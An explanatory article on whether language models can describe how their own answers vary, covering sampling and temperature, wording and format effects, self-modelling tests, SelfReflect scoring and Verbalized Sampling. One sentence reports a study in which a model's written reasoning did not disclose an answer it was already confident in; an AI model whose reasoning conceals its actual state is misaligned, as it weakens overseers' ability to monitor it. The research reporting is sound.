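# Whether language models can reason about the variability of their own answers

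## What it means for a model's answers to vary, and how its account of them is tested

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model can give different recommendations when a user asks the same question at different times, and a change of wording or format can also change the answer. The user normally sees one answer and gets no sign of the others. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether a model can describe its own variability when a user requests this in a prompt (the text a user sends). This could include naming the other answers it might have given, saying how often it would give them, and identifying what change to the question would change its answer or what it would have to ask the user to settle the matter.

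Experimenters nearly always test a model's description of how its answers vary by asking the same model the question many times and comparing its answers with the description.

### How one question comes to have many answers

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-support program has four candidate tokens for its next move, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Each token's probability is e^(score/T) divided by the sum of e^(score/T) over all the candidates, where T is the temperature, a number that the model's operator can set.

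| Next move | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same at every temperature, but a low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token and a high one spreads it out. Greedy decoding, which people usually request by setting the temperature to 0, always picks the highest-scoring token, so the model would look up the order every time. With random sampling at a temperature of 1, it would do something else in more than a third of runs.

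Each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next, so the draws compound. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of twenty tokens, too many to list with their probabilities. But most of those texts give one of a handful of answers, which are easy to count. The *answer distribution* is the set of answers a model would give to one prompt if asked many times, with the frequency of each. The *default output*, the answer the model gives when a user asks only the question, is one draw from this distribution.

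Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, and runs can differ there too. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single chain of thought is not enough to interpret such a model. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, decide 100 times per prompt whether to interview a job candidate. On the eight prompts they kept because the answers varied, the model chose yes in 46% of runs on average, a split that a single run would not have shown. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) restarted models 50 times from each step of their written reasoning and found that when a model ended in a wrong answer, that answer had rarely been nearly certain from the start.

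Users of the strongest models can no longer turn the randomness down. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the temperature setting from their requests. On OpenAI's developer forum, a poster in the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* quotes an error message indicating that GPT-5 nano accepts only the default value of 1. The thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes another indicating that token probabilities are not available for reasoning models. Outsiders who want such a model's answer distribution have to ask it the same question repeatedly and count the answers.

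Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers round when they add, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition, and servers process many users' requests in batches whose size affects that order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that server traffic can change an individual answer in this way. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these numerical differences barely affect token probabilities near 0 or 1 but considerably affect those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model has real alternatives. *Sampling variation* here means any difference between answers to an identical prompt, whether it comes from the random draw or from the computation.

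### Variation from wording and format

Rephrasing a question changes the prompt, and the new prompt has its own answer distribution. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this adds to ordinary sampling variation. It tested four models, all older than the current leaders: GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4o, Qwen-3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The questions, about 400 of them, came from SimpleQA (obscure facts), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Each question had seven equivalent wordings, and each model answered each wording five times at a temperature of 0.7. A language model wrote the rewordings, and other models checked that the meaning had survived. Human annotators agreed with these checks on 97 to 98% of the pairs they looked at.

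The researchers then took pairs of answers and counted how often one was right and the other wrong. In eleven of the twelve combinations of four models and three tests, answers to different wordings differed in this way more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rate was 6.6% for repeated answers and 17.2% for different wordings. Random sampling also contributes to the second figure, so rewording accounts for roughly ten points of it. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model gets only about 1% of questions right, so there are hardly any mismatched pairs to count. The method counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so all these percentages understate how often the answers differed.

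When the researchers spread five attempts over five wordings, the chance of at least one correct answer was 1.1 to 9.7 points higher than with five attempts at one wording, and the chance that all five were correct was 0.5 to 11.3 points lower. A user who presses "regenerate" five times therefore sees less of the variation than five people asking in their own words would.

The requested format can also change a model's answers, even when no answer is wrong. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) gave 44 models 31 prompts such as "Name a tree", once asking for a one-word reply and once asking for JSON, a bracketed data format that programs use to exchange information. Parikh identified 144 stable defaults, meaning answers that a model gives repeatedly although most other models give something else, such as Claude Fable 5 naming gouda when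 asked for a cheese. Parikh then sampled each default 20 more times in both formats. The request for JSON significantly shifted 76 of them, or 53%, where false positives would account for about 10%. When asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean in chat and always named it in JSON. When asked for a fruit in chat, GPT-5.6 Terra and Fable 5 both answered mango in all 20 runs. In JSON, Terra switched to apple in all 20 runs and Fable stayed with mango in 19.

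So a default depends on the format as well as the model. The 53% applies only to the eccentric answers that Parikh deliberately picked. The answer most popular across the whole panel in chat was still the most popular in JSON for 28 of the 31 prompts. He also tried only one phrasing of the JSON request, and acknowledges that the phrasing may explain some of the effect. Asking for JSON is a *prompt edit*, a change to wording, format or content made to see whether the answer changes. When the edit changes the model's answer, usually its most common one, the result is a *flip*.

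### Asking the model, then sampling it

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) describe the general form of the usual test in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. The experimenter shows the model a question and asks about the answers it would give. The experimenter then asks the same model the question alone several times, each in a fresh conversation, and records the answers. The conversations have to be fresh because the model takes everything earlier in a conversation as input, including its own prediction. Since a default is specific to a format, the samples have to come from the prompt that the prediction was about, even if the prediction was given in a different format.

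Zeng and colleagues test *self-modelling*, the ability to answer questions about one's own input-output behaviour. They call the model's sampled behaviour the *behavioural ground truth*. This ground truth is what the model does, whether or not its answers are correct, so a model that predicts it will get a sum wrong, and does, has predicted correctly. The test does not show whether the prediction draws on privileged access (knowledge a model has of itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks) or on general knowledge of how language models behave.

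In one of their cases, Claude Opus 4.7 had to estimate the probability that its code for measuring nested brackets would call any of a list of built-in functions, including `max()`. It estimated 0.92, reasoning that `max()` is the idiomatic choice, though the comparison could also be written by hand. Only one of its five sampled programs used a function from the list. The score on this task is 1 minus the squared error, so it scored 0.48. Five samples are few, but if the true rate had been 0.92, a result this low would occur about once in 5,000 tries, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Zeng and colleagues also report scores relative to a simple guesser, since some behaviour is easy to predict.

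Suppose a user asks a model which database program to use for a small web shop. In fifty fresh runs, the model recommends PostgreSQL 40 times (answer A), MySQL 8 times (answer B) and SQLite twice (answer C).

A test can ask the model which other answers it might give. It should name MySQL and SQLite, which appeared in the fifty runs. If it adds MongoDB, which did not appear, it may still be right, because an answer the model gives 2% of the time will be missing from fifty runs more than a third of the time.

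The model is asked how often it would give each answer. Its estimates should be close to 80%, 16% and 4%, but they needn't match exactly, because 40 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 67% to 89%. Estimates of 75%, 20% and 5% are as accurate as this test can detect, while an estimate of 99% for PostgreSQL is too high.

The experimenter asks the model what would change its answer. The model might propose adding that the shop runs on one cheap server and takes ten orders a day. The experimenter adds the sentence and samples fifty more times. If SQLite is now the most common answer, the edit has produced a flip. If PostgreSQL falls to 30 and SQLite rises to 18, the distribution has clearly moved, but a test that records only flips will count this as no change because PostgreSQL is still the most common answer. Counts of 37, 10 and 3 would not show that the edit had an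 effect, since a second run of the original question could easily produce them.

A model can also be asked what missing information would settle its answer. In the database example, the user did not say how many orders arrive at once or what the hosting company supports. Scoring the model's reply is harder here because someone has to supply the missing fact. One way is to try each possible user reply and sample again. The model picked the right thing to ask about if heavy traffic leads to PostgreSQL nearly every time and light traffic to SQLite nearly every time, but not if the counts stay at 40, 8 and 2 whatever the user replies. Some variation does not come from a missing fact. When a model is asked to name a tree, nothing the user could add would settle the choice, short of naming the tree.

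A model's confidence in PostgreSQL is its estimate of the chance that PostgreSQL is the correct answer, while its answer distribution records how often it gives that answer. A model that repeats a popular myth fifty times out of fifty has no spread and is wrong every time. A confidence of 80% in PostgreSQL also doesn't show that the model's other answers are mostly MySQL. The benchmark by Zeng and colleagues tests confidence separately from variability. In one task the model estimates its chance of answering correctly, and in others it estimates how often a feature will appear in its output or how likely an edit is to change its answer.

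### Three senses of "latent capability"

If the model recommends PostgreSQL with no caveats by default but estimates the 80/16/4 split well when asked, it is natural to call the ability latent. Researchers use that word, or the idea behind it, for quite different findings.

An ability can be latent in the sense that some prompt brings it out. When a prompt asks the model to consider alternatives, causes of variation or missing information, the response, called the *elicited output*, then contains something the default output lacks. This is the only sense of much use to a person typing into a finished product. Faghih and colleagues use a looser version, in which a question counts as latent for a model if at least one tested wording gets a correct answer. On a four-option test, blind guessing over eight wordings would meet this criterion 90% of the time.

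Researchers can also read the information from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, whether or not the model ever puts it into words. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained on those numbers. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct predicted three labels for the outside capabilities a user's request called for, before the model had written any of its reply. They got all three right for 94% of 920 requests. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes detected an answer in which the model was already strongly confident while it went on writing reasoning that did not disclose it. But a probe is itself trained on labelled examples, so its success is not evidence that any prompt would get the model to report the same thing.

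Finally, a model may show an ability only after further training. Zeng and colleagues trained models to answer questions about their own behaviour, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Self-modelling improved overall in three families of openly available models, and some of the gain carried over to kinds of question not used in training. It is hard to establish whether the models had the ability beforehand, because training can create a skill as well as draw out an existing one. Zeng and colleagues doubt that the gains consistently amount to introspection.

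## Listing the other answers a model might give

In the web-shop example, any model trained on text about databases could list plausible alternatives to PostgreSQL. It is harder to name the databases that this model would recommend in other runs and leave out those it wouldn't.

### Two early experiments

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed models their other answers instead of asking the models to list them. In the basic procedure, a model answers a question, and a second prompt then gives it the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to "True". In the extended version, the second prompt also includes several other answers sampled from the same model at a temperature of 1. Researchers still use this method. For example, *How Do Uncertainty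 Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) includes a template that introduces the samples as "ideas that were brainstormed", then gives one possible answer and asks the model to choose between true and false.

Kadavath and colleagues found that seeing the extra samples improved the models' judgements of their own answers, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 90% sure of an answer scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The samples probably help because they show whether the model answers consistently. If its other attempts at a date all match the proposed one, the model is less likely to have guessed than if they are spread over a century.

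Kadavath and colleagues also point out that a language model usually has no explicit way to tell its own samples from text that someone else put in the prompt. The improvement therefore doesn't require privileged access, and an outsider who read the same samples could use them in the same way.

Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, asked models directly to list the other answers they might give. The questions were short number sequences with more than one valid continuation. For example, 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 if the rule is 4x + 3, but with 15 if the rule combines 3x and 3 by "bitwise or", an operation on binary digits. The prompt told the models which eight families of rules were allowed, which gave them enough information to recognise the ambiguity. The models were OpenAI's text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the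 March 2023 version of GPT-4.

The researchers asked for all the possible answers and counted up to five. They scored each list for precision, the share of listed answers that are valid, and recall, the share of valid answers that are listed. If 15 and 19 are the only valid continuations, a list with just 19 has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. The models listed few wrong answers but missed many valid ones, and recall never rose above 0.41 for the next number or 0.49 for the rule. Text-davinci-003, the least capable of the three, had the highest recall for rules, but it also listed more wrong ones. Recall climbed quickly as the researchers added worked examples to the prompt, up to the ten that would fit, so the models could probably do better than these figures suggest.

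Those scores compare the lists with the valid answers, which may differ from the answers the model itself would give. Bartsch and colleagues tested the model's own alternatives separately on text-davinci-003, the only one of the three models whose token probabilities they could obtain. The valid continuations that the model had not chosen nearly always ranked above every invalid number. But the median valid alternative had a log probability of about −13.8 (roughly one chance in a million), against −20.7 (one in a billion) for invalid numbers. Fifty samples would almost certainly not contain a one-in-a-million answer, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that ordinary sampling could equally well pick the alternatives.

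They also tested whether the models could tell when their answers were consistent. They asked for the next number in a sequence in one conversation and the rule in another, and the two answers agreed 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 82% for GPT-4. They then asked each model whether its rule and its continuation were consistent. The two weaker models said yes too often, and GPT-4 said yes too rarely.

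### How SelfReflect scores a summary

*SelfReflect* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score for how well a model's ordinary-language summary of its possible answers matches the distribution of answers it actually gives. For example, if a model asked "What is the main city of France?" usually answers Paris but sometimes Toulouse or Marseille, it should say that it is 75% sure of Paris and name the other two. A summary can fail by omitting an answer, adding one that the model never gives, or misstating which answers are more likely.

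The definition of an ideal summary covers all these failures. Let A be a set of sampled answers, S the summary and B the model's next answer. The summary is ideal if I(A; B) = I(S; B), where I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Someone who has read only an ideal summary can therefore predict the next answer as well as someone who has read all the samples. Kirchhof and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to p(B | A) = p(B | S), so every possible next answer has the same probability given the summary as given the samples.

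Nobody can check that equation for every possible sentence, so they also prove that it holds exactly when the samples and the summary support the same prediction for each single word of B, given the other words. If the equation holds for whole sentences, it also holds for single words by the rules of conditional probability. In the other direction, any sentence can be turned into any other by changing one word at a time. Each change multiplies the sentence's probability by a ratio that depends only on the single-word predictions, so the ratios are the same for the samples and the summary. This means p(B | A) divided by p(B | S) is the same number for every sentence, and that number must be 1 because each set of probabilities adds up to 1. The proof assumes that no sentence has a probability of exactly zero.

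The result is a fill-in-the-blank test, with a second language model (by default Qwen2.5 7B Instruct) as the judge:

1. Sample the model 50 times on a question for reference, and 50 more times for test answers.
2. Take a test answer and blank out one word.
3. Give the judge the question, the summary and the sentence with the gap, and record the probability it assigns to each possible word.
4. Repeat this with the 50 reference samples in place of the summary.
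5. Measure how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, then average over all the words (except very common ones such as "the"), all the test answers and all the questions.

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. In an example from Kirchhof and colleagues, the question is who was the first Australian prime minister, and the judge predicts the missing surname in "Edmund _ was elected in 1901". Given a summary that gives Barton a 70% probability, the judge assigns 0.70 to "Barton" and 0.28 to "Deakin". Given the samples, it assigns them 0.78 and 0.18. The distance is about 0.10, reported as 100 because the published scores are multiplied by 1,000.

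Lower scores are better, but a score means little without others to compare it with. In one example, a model was asked who received the first Nobel Prize in Physics. It answered Röntgen in four of seven samples, Lorentz and Zeeman in two, and Becquerel in one. A summary that named only Röntgen scored 102. One that called Röntgen most likely and listed the other answers scored 84, and one that also mentioned X-rays scored 78. A summary that listed all the names but called Becquerel most likely scored 92.

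The researchers then tested the SelfReflect score on summaries whose quality they knew. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, read the sampled answers to each question and wrote a good summary, a bad one with key facts changed, and an almost-good one that left out some possibilities or details. SelfReflect ranked the good summary above the bad one in 98.8% of pairs and above the almost-good one in 93.2%. A language model that simply rated the summaries did about as well when the alternative was bad (98.3%), but when it was almost good, the model was right only 47.3% of the time, no better than chance. SelfReflect was less sensitive to frequencies. When two summaries listed the same answers and only one indicated in words which were likelier, SelfReflect ranked that one higher 73% of the time. When the summary gave percentages instead, the figure was 80%.

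Human raters also compared pairs of summaries for 200 trivia questions, with five raters per pair. Kirchhof and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.690 between SelfReflect and the majority of raters, close to the 0.723 among the raters themselves. Those figures include easy comparisons with deliberately bad summaries. For the plain answer against a chain-of-thought summary, a comparison the main experiment depends on, alpha was only 0.329 between SelfReflect and the raters, and 0.452 among the raters. Averaging over thousands of questions averages out random errors in the score, but it wouldn't remove a consistent bias for or against one style of text.

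### Asking for alternatives against sampling them

The main experiment used 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions (queries that people typed into Google), SimpleQA and TriviaQA (quiz questions). The researchers sampled each model 50 times per question at a temperature of 1. The same model then produced a summary in one of four ways. In the baseline, it gave its greedy answer with no mention of alternatives. In the second method, a prompt asked it to summarise all possible answers to the question. In the third, the chain-of-thought version, a longer prompt asked it to reason about the possible answers before summarising them. In the fourth, the researchers drew ten or twenty fresh answers, pasted them into a prompt and had the model summarise those.

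The greedy answer is a hard baseline to beat because, when a model gives the same answer every time, that answer is already the best summary. The table shows seven of the sixteen ordinary chat models that Kirchhof and colleagues tested. Its second column gives the share of questions on which all of a model's samples agreed.

| Model | One answer only | Greedy answer | Prompted summary | Chain-of-thought summary | Summary of 10 samples | Summary of 20 samples |
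|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7% | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 | 96 |
| Ministral 8B | 25% | 107 | 106 | 105 | 101 | 100 |
| Phi 4 14B | 36% | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 | 84 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 91 | 96 | 101 | 88 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 | 96 |

Asking a model to list alternative answers in a single reply beat its greedy answer for only three small models, and by two points at most. It lowered the score for most of the others, and reasoning first usually lowered it further. When the models were given twenty of their own samples to summarise, fifteen of the sixteen beat their greedy answers, and the smallest, Qwen2.5 0.5B, tied. Qwen2.5 72B gained seven points. On one set of questions, its summaries of its samples scored 88 and summaries written by people scored 90,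 so better summarising may add little.

A few samples are usually enough to find a model's common answers. An answer that a model gives 20% of the time has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in ten samples. An answer it gives 5% of the time has a 40% chance of appearing in ten samples and a 64% chance in twenty. On TriviaQA, raising the number of samples for Qwen2.5 72B from 10 to 100 improved its score only from 84 to 82 (lower is better). With ten samples, the method took 3.65 seconds of computing per question, compared with 1.56 seconds for the greedy answer. Its summaries are usually short, but they become plain lists of candidates when the model is mostly guessing. Asked for the highest award in the Boys' Brigade, a British youth organisation, Qwen2.5 72B produced a summary with eleven candidates.

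This method's success is not evidence that a model can introspect, and neither was the improvement in 2022. The model reads its samples as text and condenses them, and Gemini and the human writers did the same with samples they hadn't produced.

### Why considering the alternatives did not help

To find where the chain-of-thought summaries went wrong, Kirchhof and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify 1,500 of the questions by whether Qwen2.5 72B's samples contained more than one answer and whether its summary did.

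| | Summary gives one answer | Summary gives several |
|---|---|---|
| Samples agree | 18% | 36% |
| Samples differ | 7% | 39% |

On 36% of the questions, the summary offered alternatives even though the samples nearly all agreed. The greedy answer never mentions an alternative, so it omitted real ones on the 46% of questions where the samples differed. In showing whether the samples varied at all, the summary was right on 57% of questions and the greedy answer on 54%.

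Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the summaries hedged almost regardless of how consistent the model's answers were. Their counts do show a weak link, since the summaries hedged on 67% of questions where the samples agreed and 85% where they differed. But this link mostly reflects differences in difficulty between the tests. On SimpleQA, the hardest of the three, the summaries hedged on about 90% of questions whether or not the samples agreed.

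Needless hedging can't be the whole explanation, because the prompted summaries also did worse than the greedy answer on SimpleQA, where Qwen2.5 72B varied its answers on 82% of questions. The chain-of-thought summary scored 100 there, against 95 for the greedy answer (lower is better). The summaries named the wrong alternatives. Asked when the town of Valdivia in Colombia was founded, the model gave ten different dates in ten samples, from 1616 to 1886. Its summary listed two dates in 1679, a year that appeared in none of the samples. Asked what job a man had held at a printer's, the model answered "printer" eight times and "compositor" twice, while its summary listed printer's assistant, typesetter or proofreader. A compositor is a typesetter, so this summary was better than a word-by-word comparison suggests.

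Sometimes the reasoning led to a new answer. When asked which British A-road passes through Preston and Harrogate, Qwen2.5 72B answered A65 in seven of ten samples and A59, the correct answer, in three. After reasoning about the possibilities, it replied that no single A-road passes through both towns. Asking a model to consider alternatives changes the prompt, so it can also change the model's answers.

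The wording of the prompts may matter too. Both ask the model to summarise all possible answers to the question, and neither mentions repeated sampling or asks what the model itself would say. A model that follows them literally will list what could be true. Someone who typed "what else might it be?" into a chatbot would get the same kind of list, so the result applies to ordinary use. The result doesn't show whether a model could do better if the prompt asked it to predict its own samples. The researchers say they tried hard to optimise the prompts, though the published ones all take this form.

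A list of possible answers can be of some use to the user even when it misdescribes the answers the model would give. On Natural Questions, a language model judged that the correct answer appeared in 71.3% of greedy answers, 72.2% of prompted summaries, 74.1% of chain-of-thought summaries and 76.0% of summaries of samples. A text that names more candidates is more likely to include the right one, and the chain-of-thought summaries from Qwen2.5 72B were on average two and a half times as long as its greedy answers. Its summaries of ten samples were shorter than its chain-of-thought summaries, so length does not explain why they included the correct answer more often.

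Reasoning models did no better at describing their distributions. QwQ 32B scored 96 for the greedy answer, 105 for a summary after reasoning and 90 for a summary of twenty samples, where lower is better. A version of DeepSeek R1 built on Qwen2.5 32B scored 96, 108 and 90. But the researchers could not switch off reasoning in these two models, so they took the greedy answers and the samples from Qwen2.5 32B, the model both were developed from. That part of the experiment therefore tests whether one model can describe another's answers. The two Qwen3 models are a fairer test because the researchers could sample them without reasoning. The summary after reasoning scored slightly worse than the greedy answer for both Qwen3 32B (96 against 93) and Qwen3 8B (104 against 103), while summaries of twenty samples improved on the greedy answer by eight and fourteen points. Even in this test, the models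 used reasoning to describe answers they give without it.

Training did not help either. Kirchhof and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to directly produce 10,000 good summaries made by the sampling method. After twenty passes through examples from Natural Questions, its score on the training questions improved from 93 to 87 (lower is better). On other questions from the same set it improved only from 94 to 93, and on TriviaQA it worsened from 95 to 98. The model had apparently memorised individual summaries without learning how to write them for new questions.

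### Free lists from newer models

All the models in these experiments are at least a year older than the current leaders. In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) collected lists without extended reasoning from nine models, most of them newer, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Their method, free listing, comes from anthropology, where a fieldworker asks people to name everything they can think of in a domain and treats the items many people name early as the most central.

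Wigler and Tsfasman used 100 open-ended prompts, such as requests for a metaphor about time and for advice on managing a team. For each prompt, a model wrote up to 30 ranked lists of 25 responses, five for each combination of two templates and up to three temperatures. Software merged near-paraphrases into concepts and scored each concept with Smith's S, a measure from anthropology. A concept at rank R in a list of length L scores (L − R + 1)/L, so the first of 25 scores 1 and the last scores 0.04. A concept scores 0 for any list that omits it, and its Smith's S is its average score over all the lists.

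One of the two templates adds a short instruction to "push beyond your first instincts" and to reason toward answers rather than retrieve the obvious ones. On 65 of the 100 prompts, more than half of the concepts produced with this template were absent from the lists made with the plain template. Two lists from the same template would also differ somewhat, so the instruction accounts for only part of the difference. Even so, a model's list of alternatives evidently depends a good deal on how the user asks for it.

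A model's list can also depend on the words in the question. When models in another part of the study described themselves, 78% of the concepts they listed echoed suggestive vocabulary in the question, compared with 4% when the question left those words out. Differences between the models were more stable. Even when the experiment assigned the models fictional personalities, a simple classifier could identify which model had produced a set of concepts 88% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

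Wigler and Tsfasman argue that a model's familiar default answer can hide stable alternatives, and that repeatedly asking for lists recovers them. Their experiment cannot show how the lists relate to the defaults, because they never asked the models for a single ordinary answer. If an item recurs across thirty lists, it is a stable part of the model's response to a request for 25 ideas, but the model might never give it when asked the question plainly.

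## Knowing a spread of answers and producing it

A model that names mango every time it is asked for a fruit may still be able to state how popular other fruits are or name them in some proportion when told to, and its activations may carry information about them. Experimenters have tested all three, and a model that can do one often cannot do another.

### Told to answer "1" 49% of the time

*Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) tests models on about the simplest possible spread of answers. The researchers prompted each model to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, making 100 separate calls for each value of p. At p = 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 calls. It almost never answered "1" when p was below 50% and almost always did when p was above 50%. Raising the temperature from 1 to the maximum of 2 made almost no difference, and seven other models showed the same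 jump.

The models take the requested probability into account. Gemini picked "sun" 98% of the time when asked to choose "sun" or "moon" with equal probability, but never picked "sun" when its target fell to 49%. Models can also work out the probability themselves. In one problem, a fragment of genetic sequence matches genes A and B equally well, while 1,000 other fragments match only A and 1,500 match only B. To keep the overall proportions right, the model should assign the fragment to A with a probability of 40%. All five models that tried this calculated the 40% correctly, then chose B nearly every time.

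Always choosing the likelier option makes sense if only a single answer will be marked. If a coin lands on "1" 30% of the time, a guesser who always says "0" is right 70% of the time, while one who imitates the coin is right only 58% of the time. Yang and Zhang suspect that training on questions with one verifiable answer instilled or strengthened this habit in models. A model that reports "40% A, 60% B" but always answers B has described its strategy correctly but not its behaviour, which "I will answer B" would describe accurately.

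Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, cannot fix this. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that on some tasks the token scores of the top two options differed by more than 14 in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Since the software divides scores by the temperature, a 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. Newer models also have this problem. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers Valparaíso, Chile, when asked for a random city.

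Instruction tuning worsened a difficulty with producing a requested spread of answers that the base models already had. Jang and colleagues compared three instruction-tuned models with their base models, measuring the distance between requested and sampled proportions as SelfReflect does, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distance was about 0.2 for the base models and 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 for the tuned ones. Even the base models failed on two of the five targets.

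### Seeing one's earlier answers

Yang and Zhang then asked for two answers in one reply. The first still followed the step, but the second was "1" nearly every time at a target of 49% and almost never just above 50%. The first answer is part of the input when the model writes the second. If the first is "0" and the target is 49%, writing "1" brings the pair close to half and half. A model answering in a fresh conversation has no earlier answer to balance.

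The proportions get closer to those requested as the number of answers per reply increases. Yang and Zhang scored the average curve from 0, where it matches the requested proportions, to 1, where it is a perfect step. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.50 with two answers per reply, 0.25 with three and 0.14 with ten.

But the answers in such a reply are not independent draws. If a coin has a 15% chance of "1", ten tosses give exactly one "1" in about 35% of batches and three or more in about 18%. Over 1,000 replies of ten answers each, most models clustered heavily on exactly one "1". Qwen 3 was the exception, giving no "1" in almost 99% of replies. Taking only the last answer from each reply doesn't help much, because the share of "1"s among the tenth answers was still far from the requested rate.

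So a model can list varied answers in one reply even when its answers in separate conversations hardly vary. Composing a list with roughly the right proportions is a skill that some prompts bring out, but a user can't infer from the list what the model would answer in a new conversation.

### Verbalized Sampling

The best-known prompt for getting varied answers also relies on a single reply. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues tell the model to write five responses to each query, give each a numerical probability, and sample them at random from the full distribution. A variant asks for responses from the tails, each with a probability below 0.10. For everyday use, the prompt can be as short as "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities".

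Zhang and colleagues propose that asking a model for a distribution of answers steers it back towards the probabilities of its base model, the version before tuning. Developers tune models on human ratings, and raters favour familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had marked equally correct, the response to which a base model gave a higher probability tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. When several answers are equally good, training on such ratings should raise each base-model probability to a power γ greater than 1 and rescale the results to add up to 1. If a base model gives three jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, then with γ = 3 the tuned model gives them with probabilities of 78%, 17% and 5%. Under this theory, a request for a distribution would move the model back towards 50/30/20, which is the base model's spread and not that of the tuned model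 the user is talking to.

The experiments compared prompts that produced the same total number of responses. For stories, poems and jokes, each prompt produced 30 responses per topic. The direct prompt took 30 calls, and the list prompts took six calls of five responses each. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The table gives results for a direct request, a plain list and a list with probabilities.

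| Measure | Direct request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers found in 100 attempts, e.g. US states | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| Variety of jokes, rated by people (1 to 4) | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Variety of stories, rated by people (1 to 4) | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Variety of poems, rated by people (1 to 4) | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Mismatch with a fair die (0 is perfect) | 0.926 | 0.058 | 0.027 |

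Zhang and colleagues' main result is that the method makes creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting. For jokes, dice rolls and factual lists, most of the gain comes from asking for several answers at once, which lets the model avoid repeating itself. The probabilities seem to matter more for stories and poems, although the human ratings cover only ten topics and one model for each kind of text. The added variety can also lower quality. A judge model scored GPT-4.1's stories at 59.7 out of 100 with the direct prompt and 54.5 with the list and its probabilities.

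A later comparison was less favourable to asking for probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the answers to simple questions within 100 answers when the prompt just asked for all of them, but 87.2% when it also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B's coverage rose slightly with the request for probabilities, from 92.4% to 93.8%.

### Whether the stated probabilities describe the model

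A model could produce more diverse text while stating meaningless probabilities, so the probabilities need their own test. Zhang and colleagues compared them with how often each answer appears in RedPajama, a large public collection of the kind of text used to train language models. When Claude Sonnet 4 listed US states with probabilities, the averages over ten trials were close to the frequencies in RedPajama. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes a broader version of this test, which includes countries and programming languages and also uses text frequencies for comparison.

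That is evidence that the model can state how often people write about Ohio. It is also evidence that the numbers don't describe the model's own answers, because direct requests kept returning a few states such as California and Texas. If a model nearly always answers California but states a spread over all fifty states, bringing its numbers closer to how often people write about each state makes them a less accurate description of its own answers.

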